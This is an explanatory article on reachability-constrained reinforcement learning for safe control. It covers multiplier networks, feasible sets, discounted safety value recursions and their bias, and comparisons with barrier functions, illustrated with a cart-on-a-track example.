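# Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning with multiplier networks

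## Safe states, feasible states and constrained reinforcement learning

Reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL) is a method for training a controller, such as the software that flies a drone, to perform a task well without ever breaking a safety constraint. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed it as an alternative to the usual approach, which limits the average violation over a whole run. That average can stay within its limit even if the drone hits a wall once. RCRL instead constrains each state separately. The trained controller must stay safe permanently from every starting state where this is possible. To enforce this, the training algorithm learns a function that gives the worst future violation from each state. It also trains a second neural network, the multiplier network, which sets how heavily safety is weighted against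 reward at each state.

The qualification "where permanent safety is possible" matters because no controller can keep the system safe from some states. A fast car close to an obstacle has not yet hit anything, but braking can't stop it in time. Much of the method concerns distinguishing such states from those where a good controller can still keep the system safe.

### Basic terms

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act by trial and error. At each time step it is in a state s (for a vehicle, perhaps its position and speed) and takes an action a, such as pressing the brake. It then receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going, and moves to the next state s′. The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

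The return is the sum of all rewards along a run, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. The value function V(s) is a policy's expected return starting from s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, a recursion in which the value of s equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of s′. An algorithm can therefore learn values from single steps of experience, by moving its estimate at s slightly towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate at s′.

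Many modern algorithms are actor-critic methods. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes these methods as combining an actor, which is the policy, with a critic, which estimates the value function. Training adjusts the actor to raise the critic's estimate. RCRL is an actor-critic method with two critics, one for reward and one for safety. In its original form, it assumes a deterministic environment, where the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state.

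### Cost budgets and the single multiplier

Safety enters through a constraint function h(s), which assigns a number to every state. The state is safe when h(s) ≤ 0. The usual way to train with such a constraint is to turn it into a cost. In Yu and colleagues' version, the agent pays a cost of 1 at every step where h(s) > 0 and 0 otherwise. The cost value function V_c(s) is then the expected discounted sum of future costs from s, just as V(s) is for rewards. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) sets a budget η for this quantity:

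maximise E[V(s₀)] over policies, subject to E[V_c(s₀)] ≤ η

where E denotes the average over starting states s₀. Because the constraint concerns an average, some starting states can exceed the budget as long as others stay well below it.

Most algorithms solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative weight λ on the constraint. The two goals become one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = −E[V(s₀)] + λ (E[V_c(s₀)] − η)

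Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the policy to lower L, which means more reward and less cost, with λ setting the weight of cost relative to reward. The second changes λ in proportion to the violation, λ ← λ + α(E[V_c(s₀)] − η), where α is a small step size and λ is set to zero if it would become negative. The next policy update therefore gives cost more weight if expected cost was above the limit η, and less if it was below. The names of these algorithms usually end in "Lag", and *SGPC* (2026) lists SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and PPO-Lag among them. The first part of each name is the ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm it builds on.

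A small example shows where λ settles. Suppose that u measures how aggressively a policy drives, that its expected return is 6u − u², and that its expected cost is u. Without a constraint, the best choice is u = 3. For a given λ, the Lagrangian is smallest at u = 3 − λ/2. If the budget is 2, then λ = 0 gives u = 3, which exceeds the budget by 1, so λ rises until it reaches 2, where u = 2 and the cost equals the budget. If the budget is 4, the unconstrained choice already satisfies the constraint and λ stays at zero.

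This pattern is general and is called complementary slackness. At the optimum, either the constraint is slack and the multiplier is zero, or the multiplier is positive and the constraint holds with equality. The product λ(E[V_c(s₀)] − η) is zero in both cases. The update rule lowers λ toward zero while there is slack and raises it while there is a violation, so λ can settle at a positive value only where cost equals the budget. If no policy can meet the constraint, λ grows without limit. The exact statement of complementary slackness requires some regularity conditions on the problem, which neural networks do not in general satisfy. The size of a positive multiplier measures how much return the policy gives up to meet the constraint. In the example, λ = 2 means that a slightly larger budget would add about two units of return per unit of budget.

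A single multiplier applies the same trade-off between reward and safety in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this makes policies too cautious in low-risk states and too bold in high-risk ones. Giving each state its own multiplier avoids the problem, and complementary slackness then applies state by state. It also raises the question of which states have a constraint that at least one policy can satisfy, which can be left aside when the constraint is only on an average.

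### Safe now and safe for ever

Yu and colleagues distinguish safe states from feasible states. A state s is safe if it satisfies the constraint now, meaning h(s) ≤ 0. A state is feasible if at least one policy, starting from there, satisfies the constraint at every future step. The set of all feasible states is the largest feasible set, S_f. Every feasible state is safe, but not every safe state is feasible.

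A cart on a straight track illustrates the difference. Yu and colleagues use this system, which control engineers call a double integrator, as their simplest test. Its state consists of a position x and a velocity v, and the action is an acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5. The position must stay between −5 and 5 and the speed must not exceed 5, so the constraint function is h(s) = max(|x|, |v|) − 5.

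Under full braking at 0.5, a cart with speed v needs a distance of v²/(2 × 0.5) = v² to stop. A cart at position 3 moving right at speed 1 needs 1 unit and halts at position 4, so its state is feasible. At speed 2 it would need 4 units, but only 2 remain before position 5. Even with the brakes fully on from the start, it passes position 5 after about 1.2 time units at a speed of about 1.4. The constraint function gives h = −2 for both starting states, so its current value does not show which cart can stop in time.

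The full boundary follows from the same calculation. Braking at 0.5 lowers v² by exactly 1 for each unit of distance, and no permitted action lowers it faster. A cart moving right from x therefore cannot come to rest before x + v². If x + v² > 5, every policy ends in a violation. If x + v² ≤ 5, full braking followed by standing still keeps the cart safe for ever. Motion to the left is the mirror image, so the exact feasible set is:

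- for v ≥ 0: x + v² ≤ 5 (with x ≥ −5)
- for v ≤ 0: x − v² ≥ −5 (with x ≤ 5)

| Position | Velocity | Earliest stopping point | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | Feasible |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | Safe but infeasible |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | Feasible |
| −4 | 3 | 5 | Feasible, on the boundary |
| 0 | 3 | 9 | Safe but infeasible |

The speed limit of 5 does not affect the boundary. Even a cart at the far left end of the track has only 10 units to stop in, so no feasible state has a speed above √10, or about 3.16.

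At a given positive velocity v, the feasible positions run from −5 to 5 − v², a width of 10 − v². Integrating this width from v = 0 to v = √10 gives an area of (20/3)√10, or about 21.1. The left-moving half has the same area, so the feasible set has a total area of about 42.2. The safe box measures 10 by 10, so only about 42% of the safe states are feasible. A policy that avoids only current violations would treat the other 58% as acceptable.

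Feasibility can also be defined for a single policy, whose feasible set contains the states from which that policy stays safe. For example, a policy that brakes at only 0.25 and then stands still needs twice the distance to stop, and the same integral gives a feasible set of about 30% of the box. A policy that always accelerates to the right has an empty feasible set. S_f is the union of these sets over all policies.

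*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses an emergency braking task to show how a controller can reach a state where violating a constraint is unavoidable. The controller plans five steps ahead and checks the distance constraint only over those steps. At first its plans satisfy the constraint, so it keeps its speed up. When the obstacle comes within the planning window, the controller brakes as hard as it can but still violates the constraint. Inadequate training can have the same result. After 50 training steps, a reinforcement learning policy in the same task drove into states it could not recover from, but after 10,000 steps its trajectory avoided them.

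Braking tasks are popular in this field because results can be checked against a known correct answer. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) compares several algorithms on a braking task from 15 starting states. PPO-Lag, which uses a single multiplier, was one of three algorithms that failed to stop in time from at least one starting state.

Papers on reachability often use "safe set" for what this account calls the feasible set. Some also use the opposite sign convention. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), for instance, gives values of zero and above to the states that can remain safe.

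### From control theory to RCRL

The problem of computing feasible sets predates its use in reinforcement learning. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reviews the main rigorous tool for it in control theory, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. The analysis starts from the states to avoid and works backwards to every state from which the system could end up there despite the best possible control. In one example, two aircraft must stay five miles apart horizontally. The analysis treats this as a game in which one aircraft tries to keep its distance and the other, as a worst case, tries to close it. The solution is a value function whose sign separates infeasible states from feasible ones. It also provides a control rule that keeps the system out of the states to avoid.

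The drawback is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, because standard solvers compute the value function on a grid that covers the state space. At 100 points per variable, the cart's grid has 10,000 points. A drone moving in a vertical plane has six state variables, so its grid has a trillion. Six variables is also about the most that engineers have managed in practice with this approach, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024). The solvers also require a model of the system's dynamics.

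Reinforcement learning can handle many more variables and can learn from a simulator alone, but its standard algorithms add up rewards over time, whereas safety depends on the single worst moment. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, closed much of this gap by adding a discount factor to the worst-case recursion, so that standard learning methods converge when applied to it. They checked the results against analytic and numerical solutions, then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. However, Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, object that the discount does not derive from any objective defined over whole trajectories, and that approximate learning is not guaranteed to reach the exact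 reachability solution.

Fisac and colleagues' method produces the safest possible policy and ignores the task, so a cart under such a policy might never go anywhere. In 2021, other researchers tried to remedy this in simulated car racing by training a task policy and a safety policy and switching between them. In *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021), Ma, Guan and colleagues developed the other main component of RCRL, a neural network that outputs a separate multiplier for each state. They still constrained expected discounted cost, but now applied the limit to every feasible starting state.

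RCRL, published in 2022 by some of the same authors, combines these two lines of work. It keeps the multiplier network and replaces the cost limit with a reachability constraint, which requires the worst future value of h, written V_h(s), to be at most zero at every feasible starting state. A single policy then handles both the task and safety. Earlier attempts to bring feasible sets into reinforcement learning mostly relied on hand-designed energy functions, which tend to rule out some feasible states.

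A year later, *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to random environments with RESPO (Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization). When chance affects the next state, a state is seldom clearly feasible or infeasible, so RESPO estimates the probability of a future violation. It also changes the objective for infeasible states, because a policy that only minimises its worst violation may never return to safety even when it could.

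Researchers still use both RCRL's constrained problem and its multiplier network. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) adopts the constrained problem for policies built on diffusion models, which are best known for generating images. The multiplier network has proved harder to train than a single multiplier, and Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to stop it from oscillating.

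## The safety value function

RCRL judges a policy by the worst moment of its future. In a deterministic environment, a fixed policy π starting from a state s follows a single trajectory s₀ = s, s₁, s₂ and so on. The safety value function is the largest value of h along that trajectory:

V_h(s) = max over t ≥ 0 of h(s_t)

The feasible set of the policy is the set of states where V_h(s) ≤ 0. Starting from one of these states, even the worst state on the trajectory satisfies the constraint, so the policy stays safe forever. From any other state, the policy will violate the constraint at some step. The magnitude of V_h is the remaining margin when V_h is negative and the size of the worst violation when it is positive. Unlike the cost value function V_c, V_h does not depend on how long a violation lasts, so a violation at h = 2 gives the same value whether it lasts one step or a hundred.

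The best achievable value from s is the minimum over all policies:

V_h^min(s) = min over π of V_h(s)

Yu and colleagues call this the optimal safety value function. The states where it is at most zero make up the largest feasible set S_f. For the cart at position 3 moving right at speed 1, V_h^min is −1 because full braking stops it at position 4. A policy that brakes half as hard stops the cart at position 5, so V_h for that policy is 0.

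### Two recursions

To learn V_h from single steps of experience, an algorithm needs a recursion like the Bellman equation. It comes from separating the first term of the maximum from the rest:

V_h(s) = max{h(s₀), h(s₁), h(s₂), …} = max{h(s₀), max{h(s₁), h(s₂), …}}

The inner maximum covers the trajectory from s₁ onwards. The policy chooses its action from the current state alone, and the environment always responds in the same way. The policy would therefore follow the same trajectory if it started at s₁, so the inner maximum equals V_h(s₁). Writing s′ for the next state gives

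V_h(s) = max{h(s), V_h(s′)}

Yu and colleagues call this the self-consistency condition. It holds at every state for every policy, and it implies that V_h(s) ≥ V_h(s′). The safety value therefore never rises along the policy's trajectory, so a policy that starts inside its feasible set never leaves it.

The corresponding recursion for the safest policy is the safety Bellman equation, which Yu and colleagues take from Fisac and colleagues:

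V_h^min(s) = max{h(s), min over a of V_h^min(s′)}

The next state s′ depends on the action a. The term h(s) is outside the minimum because no action can change the current state. After the first action, V_h^min(s′) is the lowest worst violation still achievable, so the best first action is the one that minimizes it.

The self-consistency condition evaluates a given policy, whereas the safety Bellman equation also takes the minimum over actions, and it has no reward term. A policy that follows this minimum always takes the action that gives the largest safety margin. It would push a cart at rest near the right-hand end of the track back towards the middle, where h is lowest, even if all the reward were at the right-hand end. The constraint does not require this, since a margin of 2 satisfies it as well as a margin of 3.

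Yu and colleagues observe that the safest action is necessary only on the boundary of the feasible set. Further inside, the policy can choose actions to increase reward, as when a robotic arm has to catch objects quickly while keeping its torques within limits. RCRL therefore uses the self-consistency condition to learn V_h for the current policy, and updates the policy using a separate objective. Because V_h describes only the current policy, a state with V_h(s) > 0 may still be feasible under a better one.

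### Why learning needs a contraction

Temporal-difference learning, the standard way to learn values from single steps, moves the current estimate V(s) a fraction α of the way towards a target after each observed step from s to s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α(target − V(s))

Using the obvious target, max{h(s), V(s′)}, can produce the wrong values because V_h is not the only function that satisfies the self-consistency condition. For a cart standing still, s′ = s, so the condition becomes V(s) = max{h(s), V(s)}, which holds for any V(s) at or above h(s). If the estimate starts too high, the update leaves it there, and the error spreads to every state that leads to this one.

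*A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh et al., 2018) gives a more extreme case. Any constant function above every value of h also satisfies the recursion, although it would make the whole state space infeasible. Repeated updates still converge to the correct value function if they start from V = h, because k sweeps over all states then give the worst h within the next k steps. A neural network starts from more or less arbitrary values instead.

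Fisac and colleagues' solution is to mix the current value of h into the target:

target = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), V(s′)}

For the cart at rest, the only solution is now V(s) = h(s). More generally, let B be the operation that replaces V by this target at every state at once, and let ‖V − W‖ be the largest difference between two functions V and W at any state. Then

|BV(s) − BW(s)| = γ |max{h(s), V(s′)} − max{h(s), W(s′)}| ≤ γ |V(s′) − W(s′)| ≤ γ ‖V − W‖

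The terms (1 − γ)h(s) cancel, which gives the equality. The first inequality holds because raising two numbers to h(s) whenever they are below it cannot increase the difference between them. The second holds because the difference at one state is at most the largest difference over all states. The same proof covers the version with a minimum over actions, because the minima of two lists differ by at most the largest difference between matching entries.

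An operation that shrinks all differences by a factor below 1 is a contraction. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying it repeatedly converges to that point from any start. After n sweeps, the error is at most γⁿ times the initial error. A hundredfold reduction is guaranteed after about 460 sweeps with γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 with γ = 0.999. Akametalu and colleagues checked convergence from different starting points with an earlier discounted recursion, using a double integrator on a grid of 161 by 161 points. Starting from zero everywhere, they obtained the same solution as from the usual starting point, to within 0.0003.

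In their 2024 survey, Ganai and colleagues explain that temporal-difference learning needs this property to guarantee convergence to a unique solution. The estimate at s′ is part of the target for s, so errors in the first carry into the second. These errors are guaranteed to disappear only if each update passes on less error than it receives. The guarantee applies when the algorithm stores a separate value for each state. In a neural network, an update at one state also changes the values at others, so the proof no longer applies.

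### The bias towards feasibility

The fixed point of the discounted recursion, written V_γ here, is not V_h. Suppose that h is −1 at every step until a certain violation of +1 occurs k steps ahead, and that h never exceeds 1 afterwards. The true safety value is +1 however far away the violation is. The discounted value is also 1 at the violating state itself, but at each earlier state

V_γ(s) = −(1 − γ) + γV_γ(s′), or equivalently V_γ(s) + 1 = γ(V_γ(s′) + 1)

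Each step back in time multiplies V_γ + 1 by γ. At the violation this quantity is 2, so k steps earlier

V_γ(s) = 2γᵏ − 1

This value is negative once γᵏ falls below one half, which first happens at k = 69 when γ = 0.99. A state from which violation is certain but at least 69 steps away therefore counts as feasible, even if learning has converged perfectly.

If h is −a before the violation and +b at its worst, the same argument gives

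V_γ(s) = (a + b)γᵏ − a

which is at most zero when k ≥ ln(1 + b/a) / ln(1/γ). The table gives the smallest such k.

| Depth of violation relative to earlier margin, b/a | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 96 |
| 1 | 7 | 69 | 693 |
| 10 | 23 | 239 | 2,397 |

Discounting hides shallow violations first. From a state just outside S_f, even the best policy breaks the constraint slightly, so the errors concentrate along the boundary that the method is meant to find. For example, with steps of 0.1 time units and γ = 0.99, a cart at position 3 with speed 1.45 overshoots the limit by 0.10 under full braking, but its discounted value is −0.10, which wrongly marks the state as safe.

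The exact discounted value never exceeds V_h. If an estimate is at or below V_h at every state, then h(s) and max{h(s), V(s′)} are both at most V_h(s), and so is the target, which is a weighted average of the two. Sweeps that start from V = h therefore stay at or below V_h, and so does their limit, the exact discounted value. Classifying states by this value never labels a state unsafe if the policy keeps it safe, but it can label a state safe when the policy will fail from there.

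Raising γ towards 1 shrinks the bias. For γ close to 1, the critical k is roughly ln(1 + b/a)/(1 − γ), so reducing 1 − γ tenfold gives about ten times as much warning. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits Fisac and colleagues with the result that V_γ approaches V_h as γ approaches 1. For any fixed γ below 1, a violation can still be too distant or too shallow to detect.

Ganai and colleagues' survey says that Fisac and colleagues' recursion does not exactly solve the discounted Hamilton-Jacobi equation behind Akametalu and colleagues' version, but is a tighter contraction that allows faster learning. The survey also defines h to be zero at safe states and positive elsewhere, which changes the bias. With a = 0, the formula gives V_γ = bγᵏ, which is positive for every doomed state, so the sign is always right. The value still shrinks as the violation gets further away. At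 γ = 0.99, a violation of 1 that is 500 steps ahead has a discounted value of 0.007, which a trained network can hardly distinguish from zero. This convention also gives every feasible state the value zero, however far it is from the boundary.

Akametalu and colleagues recognised the bias in their own version and proposed a stricter threshold. In the sign convention used here, if h is never below −L and every doomed state reaches its worst violation within K steps, then every doomed state has a discounted value above −L(1 − γᴷ). The same bound holds for Fisac and colleagues' recursion. Rejecting all states above this threshold catches every doomed state but also rejects many feasible ones. For the cart, with L = 5, K = 50 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is about −1.97, which excludes a cart standing still at position 3.1. In Akametalu and colleagues' double integrator experiment, the true boundary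 lay between the sets given by the original and stricter thresholds, and weaker discounting brought these sets closer together.

### The cost of a higher γ

A γ close to 1 makes learning slower and more sensitive to error. Akametalu and colleagues cite a standard result that the distance between an estimate and the fixed point is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest gap between the estimate and its target. If the estimate is within 0.01 of its target at every state, it can still be wrong by up to 1 at γ = 0.99 and up to 10 at γ = 0.999.

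The bound for the resulting policy is looser still. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) quotes a theorem that limits how far the policy's value can be from the best achievable value when every sweep is slightly inaccurate. The limit grows with 1/(1 − γ)². For the discounted safety recursion at γ = 0.99, a fitting error of 0.01 per sweep allows a shortfall of up to 198, far beyond the range of h in most problems. These are worst cases, and actual errors may be much smaller.

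Chen and colleagues describe stability and accuracy as coupled because a single parameter, γ, controls both. A common compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training. In the baseline they tested, γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99, so the 69-step limit in the example above would still apply at the end of training.

Their alternative looks ahead a random number of steps n, records the worst h over those steps, and includes the current estimate at the final state only with probability δⁿ. The parameter λ (here not a Lagrange multiplier) sets the average number of steps to 1/(1 − λ), which is 100 for λ = 0.99. The update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, and its fixed point approaches V_h as λ approaches 1, so accuracy no longer requires weakening the contraction. On simulated and real humanoid robots, Chen and colleagues found that this method identified the boundary of the safe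 set and the remaining margin more accurately than the one-step discounted target did.

Lee and colleagues avoid discounting. They consider safety up to a fixed final time, divide that period into slices and work backwards from the end. The recursion for each slice averages the next slice's value, which is already known, with the current slice's value one move ahead. This averaging makes the recursion a contraction, and the solution converges to the undiscounted one as the time steps shrink. Unlike RCRL, the method needs a model of the system's dynamics.

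### Random transitions

The proof of the self-consistency condition assumes that each state has a single successor. When the next state is random, the natural replacement for V_h is the expected worst value of h. This replacement does not satisfy the recursion, because the expectation of a maximum can exceed the maximum of the expectations.

Suppose h(s) = −0.2 and the next state has a safety value of −1 with probability 0.9 and +1 with probability 0.1. Taking the maximum of h(s) and the next state's value first, then averaging, gives 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.08. Averaging the next state's value first gives −0.8, and the maximum of h(s) and that average is −0.2. Yu and colleagues put the expectation outside the maximum in their training target, which is also what an algorithm estimates when it learns from one sampled step at a time. Under RCRL's assumption of deterministic transitions,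 both orders give the same result.

In the example, both results are negative even though one run in ten ends in a violation, because the large margin in the other nine outweighs it. Ganai and colleagues conclude that the expected worst value is useless for a constraint that must always hold, so RESPO uses the probability of a violation.

The same gap between the two orders appears in the discounting. Chen and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues for another step. Under this interpretation, V_γ equals the expected worst h over an episode of random length for the steady approach to a violation considered earlier, but not in general. For example, if h is 0, then −1, then +1 forever, and γ = 0.5, the episode reaches the third state with probability 0.25. The expected worst value is therefore 0.25, but the recursion gives V_γ = 0.

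### Learned values as certificates

A function V can prove that a policy is safe even if it differs from V_h. It only needs to satisfy V(s) ≥ h(s) and V(s) ≥ V(s′) at every state s, where s′ is the next state under the policy. If V starts at or below zero, it then never rises above zero, and neither does h. The discounted value fails the second condition even when it is exact. In the earlier example, it rises from below zero to +1 on the way to the violation.

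Another problem with a trained network is that training compares it with its target only at sampled states, and reduces only the average error there. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of neural barrier functions, which need separate verification because training enforces their conditions only on samples. If the conditions fail at even one unsampled state, the system can leave the supposedly safe set.

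Lee and colleagues measured how often such errors occur in neural networks trained without a discount by counting the states that a network classified as safe but from which its own controller failed. For DeepReach, an established neural solver for reachability problems, this was 81% of the supposedly safe states in a vertical drone task, even at its best learning rate. Their own method reduced the error rate to 0.06%, but its rate was 3% on a system with 40 state variables. A low overall rate does not rule out local failures. An improved version of DeepReach had a rate of only 0.25% on the 40-variable system, yet the boundary of its safe set had the wrong number of curves in 72 of 100 two-dimensional slices.

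*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) studies tasks in which a system must reach a target without failing on the way. It treats the learned policy as an "untrusted oracle" under a supervisory controller, and its guarantee depends on that controller. RCRL runs its learned policy directly, so its safety in practice depends on how accurately the network has learned V_h.

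## The constrained problem and the largest feasible set

RCRL uses the condition V_h(s) ≤ 0 as its constraint. Let d₀ be the probability distribution from which training draws starting states, and let S₀ be the set of states it can draw. Yu and colleagues state the RCRL problem as follows:

maximise E[V(s)·1(s ∈ S_f) − V_h(s)·1(s ∉ S_f)] over policies π

subject to V_h(s) ≤ 0 for every s in S_f ∩ S₀

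E averages over starting states drawn from d₀. The indicator 1(·) equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If the starting state is feasible, the policy must collect as much reward as possible without ever violating the constraint. If it is infeasible, reward does not count, and the policy must minimize its worst violation.

The average applies only to the objective. Unlike a cost budget, the constraint holds separately at each feasible starting state.

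### Why there are two cases

From an infeasible state, V_h is positive under every policy, so the problem would have no solution if the constraint covered these states too. If they were left out altogether, the policy could maximise reward from there however bad the violation. The second term of the objective prevents this. For the infeasible cart at position 3 with speed 2, the term favours full braking, which stops the cart at position 7 (V_h = 2), over braking half as hard, which stops it at position 11 (V_h = 6).

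The objective adds a return to a violation, which have different units, but their relative scale does not matter for an unrestricted policy that is safe from every state in S_f. Such a policy never leaves S_f when it starts inside, so its actions outside S_f do not affect the return from feasible states. A trajectory that starts outside S_f may enter it later, as when a cart at rest at position 6 drives back onto the track, but by then the worst violation has already happened, so the actions inside S_f do not affect V_h at the starting state. The return and the violation can therefore be optimized separately. With a neural network this separation is only partial, because the same weights determine the actions in every state.

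When the starting states include all of S_f, the constraint is equivalent to choosing, at every feasible state, an action that leads to another feasible state. A policy that does this satisfies the constraint because it stays in S_f forever, and every state in S_f is safe. Conversely, a policy with V_h(s) ≤ 0 also has V_h(s′) ≤ 0 at the next state s′, so s′ is feasible. Every feasible state has such an action, because some policy keeps the system safe from there. A single policy can therefore satisfy all the constraints at once, even though the definition of S_f allows a different policy for each state. Inside S_f, the RCRL problem is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with some actions forbidden.

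### The largest-feasible-set proposition

Yu and colleagues prove that if S₀ contains all of S_f, every policy that satisfies the constraints of the RCRL problem has S_f as its feasible set.

The feasible set of any policy lies inside S_f, because S_f contains every state from which at least one policy stays safe. Conversely, if S₀ contains S_f, then S_f ∩ S₀ = S_f, so a policy that satisfies the constraint has V_h(s) ≤ 0 at every state in S_f. By definition, these states all belong to the policy's feasible set, which therefore equals S_f.

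The result follows almost directly from how the problem is written. It does not involve reward, so it also applies to policies that perform the task badly. For example, a cart that always brakes fully and then stands still has the largest possible feasible set but may earn no reward. Performance benefits because the constraint forbids no more than safety requires, so the policy can use any route through S_f.

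The conclusion can fail badly if the starting states do not cover all of S_f. For example, if training always starts the cart at rest, the learned policy might not accelerate a cart at rest but accelerate a moving cart in its direction of travel. This policy satisfies the constraint at every starting state within the track, yet it fails from every state with non-zero speed. Its feasible set is a line segment with no area, while S_f covers 42% of the safe box. In general, the constraints guarantee safety only from the feasible starting states and the states that the policy reaches from them.

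Yu and colleagues suggest drawing starting states uniformly from the set of all safe states, which contains S_f. This requires a simulator that can place the system in any safe state, and 58% of the cart's runs then start from infeasible states. The starting ranges in their drone task are wide but do not cover all of S_f. The drone must keep its altitude between 0.5 and 1.5, and its training runs start at horizontal positions from −1.5 to 1.5. A drone hovering at horizontal position 1.8 and altitude 1 is feasible, but no run starts there, so the proposition does not strictly apply.

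The constraint must also hold at every feasible starting state, and a small error in the policy can violate it at all of them. Suppose a cart policy accelerates to the right until x + v² = 5.05 and then brakes fully. It starts braking slightly too late and stops at position 5.05. This happens from every feasible state, so V_h is 0.05 throughout S_f and the policy's feasible set is empty. The discounted safety value tends to miss shallow violations like this one.

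The proposition describes policies that satisfy the constraints but does not guarantee that training will find one. The problem statement also uses S_f, which is unknown in advance for most systems. A 2024 survey by Ganai and colleagues describes the formulation as assuming an oracle that identifies the states in S_f, but the training algorithm has no such oracle.

It also matters that V_h belongs to the policy under training. Yang and colleagues analyse an alternative that requires the safety value function of a fixed earlier policy to be at most zero at the current and next states, which can confine the new policy to the earlier one's feasible set. If the earlier policy brakes the cart at half strength, that set covers only 30% of the safe box. Repeating the process with each improved policy can enlarge the set until it reaches S_f.

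### Hand-designed energy functions

An energy function replaces S_f with a set that an engineer chooses. It assigns a number to each state, accepts states where the number is at most zero, and comes with a condition on each step that is meant to keep the system among the accepted states. Yu and colleagues compare RCRL with two types, control barrier functions and safety indices. Their barrier condition is

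ḣ(s) + μh(s) ≤ 0

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes over time and μ is a constant between 0 and 1, which they set to 0.1. Ganai and colleagues use a condition of the same form as a baseline for RESPO.

To see why the condition gives safety, let m = −h be the remaining margin. The condition becomes ṁ ≥ −μm, so the margin shrinks at most exponentially, with m(t) ≥ m(0)e^(−μt), and a positive margin never reaches zero.

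For the cart's right-hand position limit alone, h = x − 5 and ḣ = v, so the condition becomes v ≤ μ(5 − x). At position 0 with μ = 0.1, it allows speeds up to 0.5, while the true limit is √5, or about 2.24. When the mirror-image condition for leftward motion is included, the accepted states make up 10% of the safe box.

Raising μ helps only up to a point. A cart that follows the line v = μ(5 − x) must decelerate at μv, which is greatest at the left-hand end, where v = 10μ and μv = 10μ². The cart can brake at no more than 0.5, so if μ exceeds about 0.22, the condition accepts some states from which the cart cannot stop in time. Even at this limit, the accepted states cover only 22% of the box, about half of S_f, because a straight line cannot match the curve v² = 5 − x.

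The safety index has the form

φ(s) = σ − (−h(s))ⁿ + kḣ(s)

and the constraint on each step is φ(s′) ≤ max{φ(s) − ε, 0}. The constant σ adds a fixed margin, n shapes the boundary, and k determines how much the speed of approach counts. When φ is above ε, it must fall by at least ε per step. Otherwise it must be at or below zero at the next step. Yu and colleagues use σ = 0.1, n = 2, k = 1 and ε = 0.1. Applied to the cart's right-hand limit, this index accepts speeds up to (5 − x)² − 0.1.

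The table compares the highest rightward speeds that these rules accept, again considering only the position limit.

| Position | True limit | Barrier, μ = 0.1 | Barrier, μ = 0.5 | Safety index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.24 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 24.90 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 3.90 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The safety index is far too permissive at position 3 and too strict at position 4.5. Yu and colleagues chose its parameters for other tasks, and a designer working on the cart would choose different ones. Still, the example shows that poorly chosen parameters can make an energy function unsafe as well as conservative. Yang and colleagues observed this in their emergency braking task. An index with n = 2 and k = 5 violated a published design rule for systems with limited brakes, and it accepted some states from which its constraint later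 became impossible to satisfy.

The barrier baseline is also simple. For the cart, ḣ = v does not contain the acceleration, so the current action cannot immediately correct a violation of the condition. Yang and colleagues explain that high-order barrier functions solve this by including higher time derivatives of h, in which the action appears.

A well-designed barrier function or safety index can remove the gap to S_f entirely. In the same braking task, Yang and colleagues test the barrier function B = −d + kv², where d is the distance to the obstacle. The car can brake at 10 m/s², so it needs a distance of v²/20 to stop, and k = 0.05 gives exactly the largest feasible set. Setting k = 0.5 gives a much smaller set, equivalent to brakes ten times weaker. A safety index with n = 0.5 and k = 0.23 also reproduces the largest set. However, these designs depend on a stopping-distance formula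 that already describes S_f. No such formula was available for a unicycle with four state variables steering around an obstacle, and the hand-designed barriers gave a much smaller feasible region than a learned reachability function.

In return, energy functions can provide a proof of safety. With a model of the dynamics, an engineer can check that every accepted state has a permitted action that satisfies the condition. If so, a system that starts in an accepted state and takes such actions stays safe for all time. A neural network trained to approximate V_h gives no such guarantee. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend hand-designed invariant sets for low-dimensional systems with known dynamics, where safety matters more than performance. Barrier functions also make a controller slow down early, because they limit how fast B can rise. In the braking task with k = 0.05, the car braked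 sooner than under a reachability constraint with the same feasible set. Braking sooner reduces performance somewhat but probably leaves more room for errors in the model.

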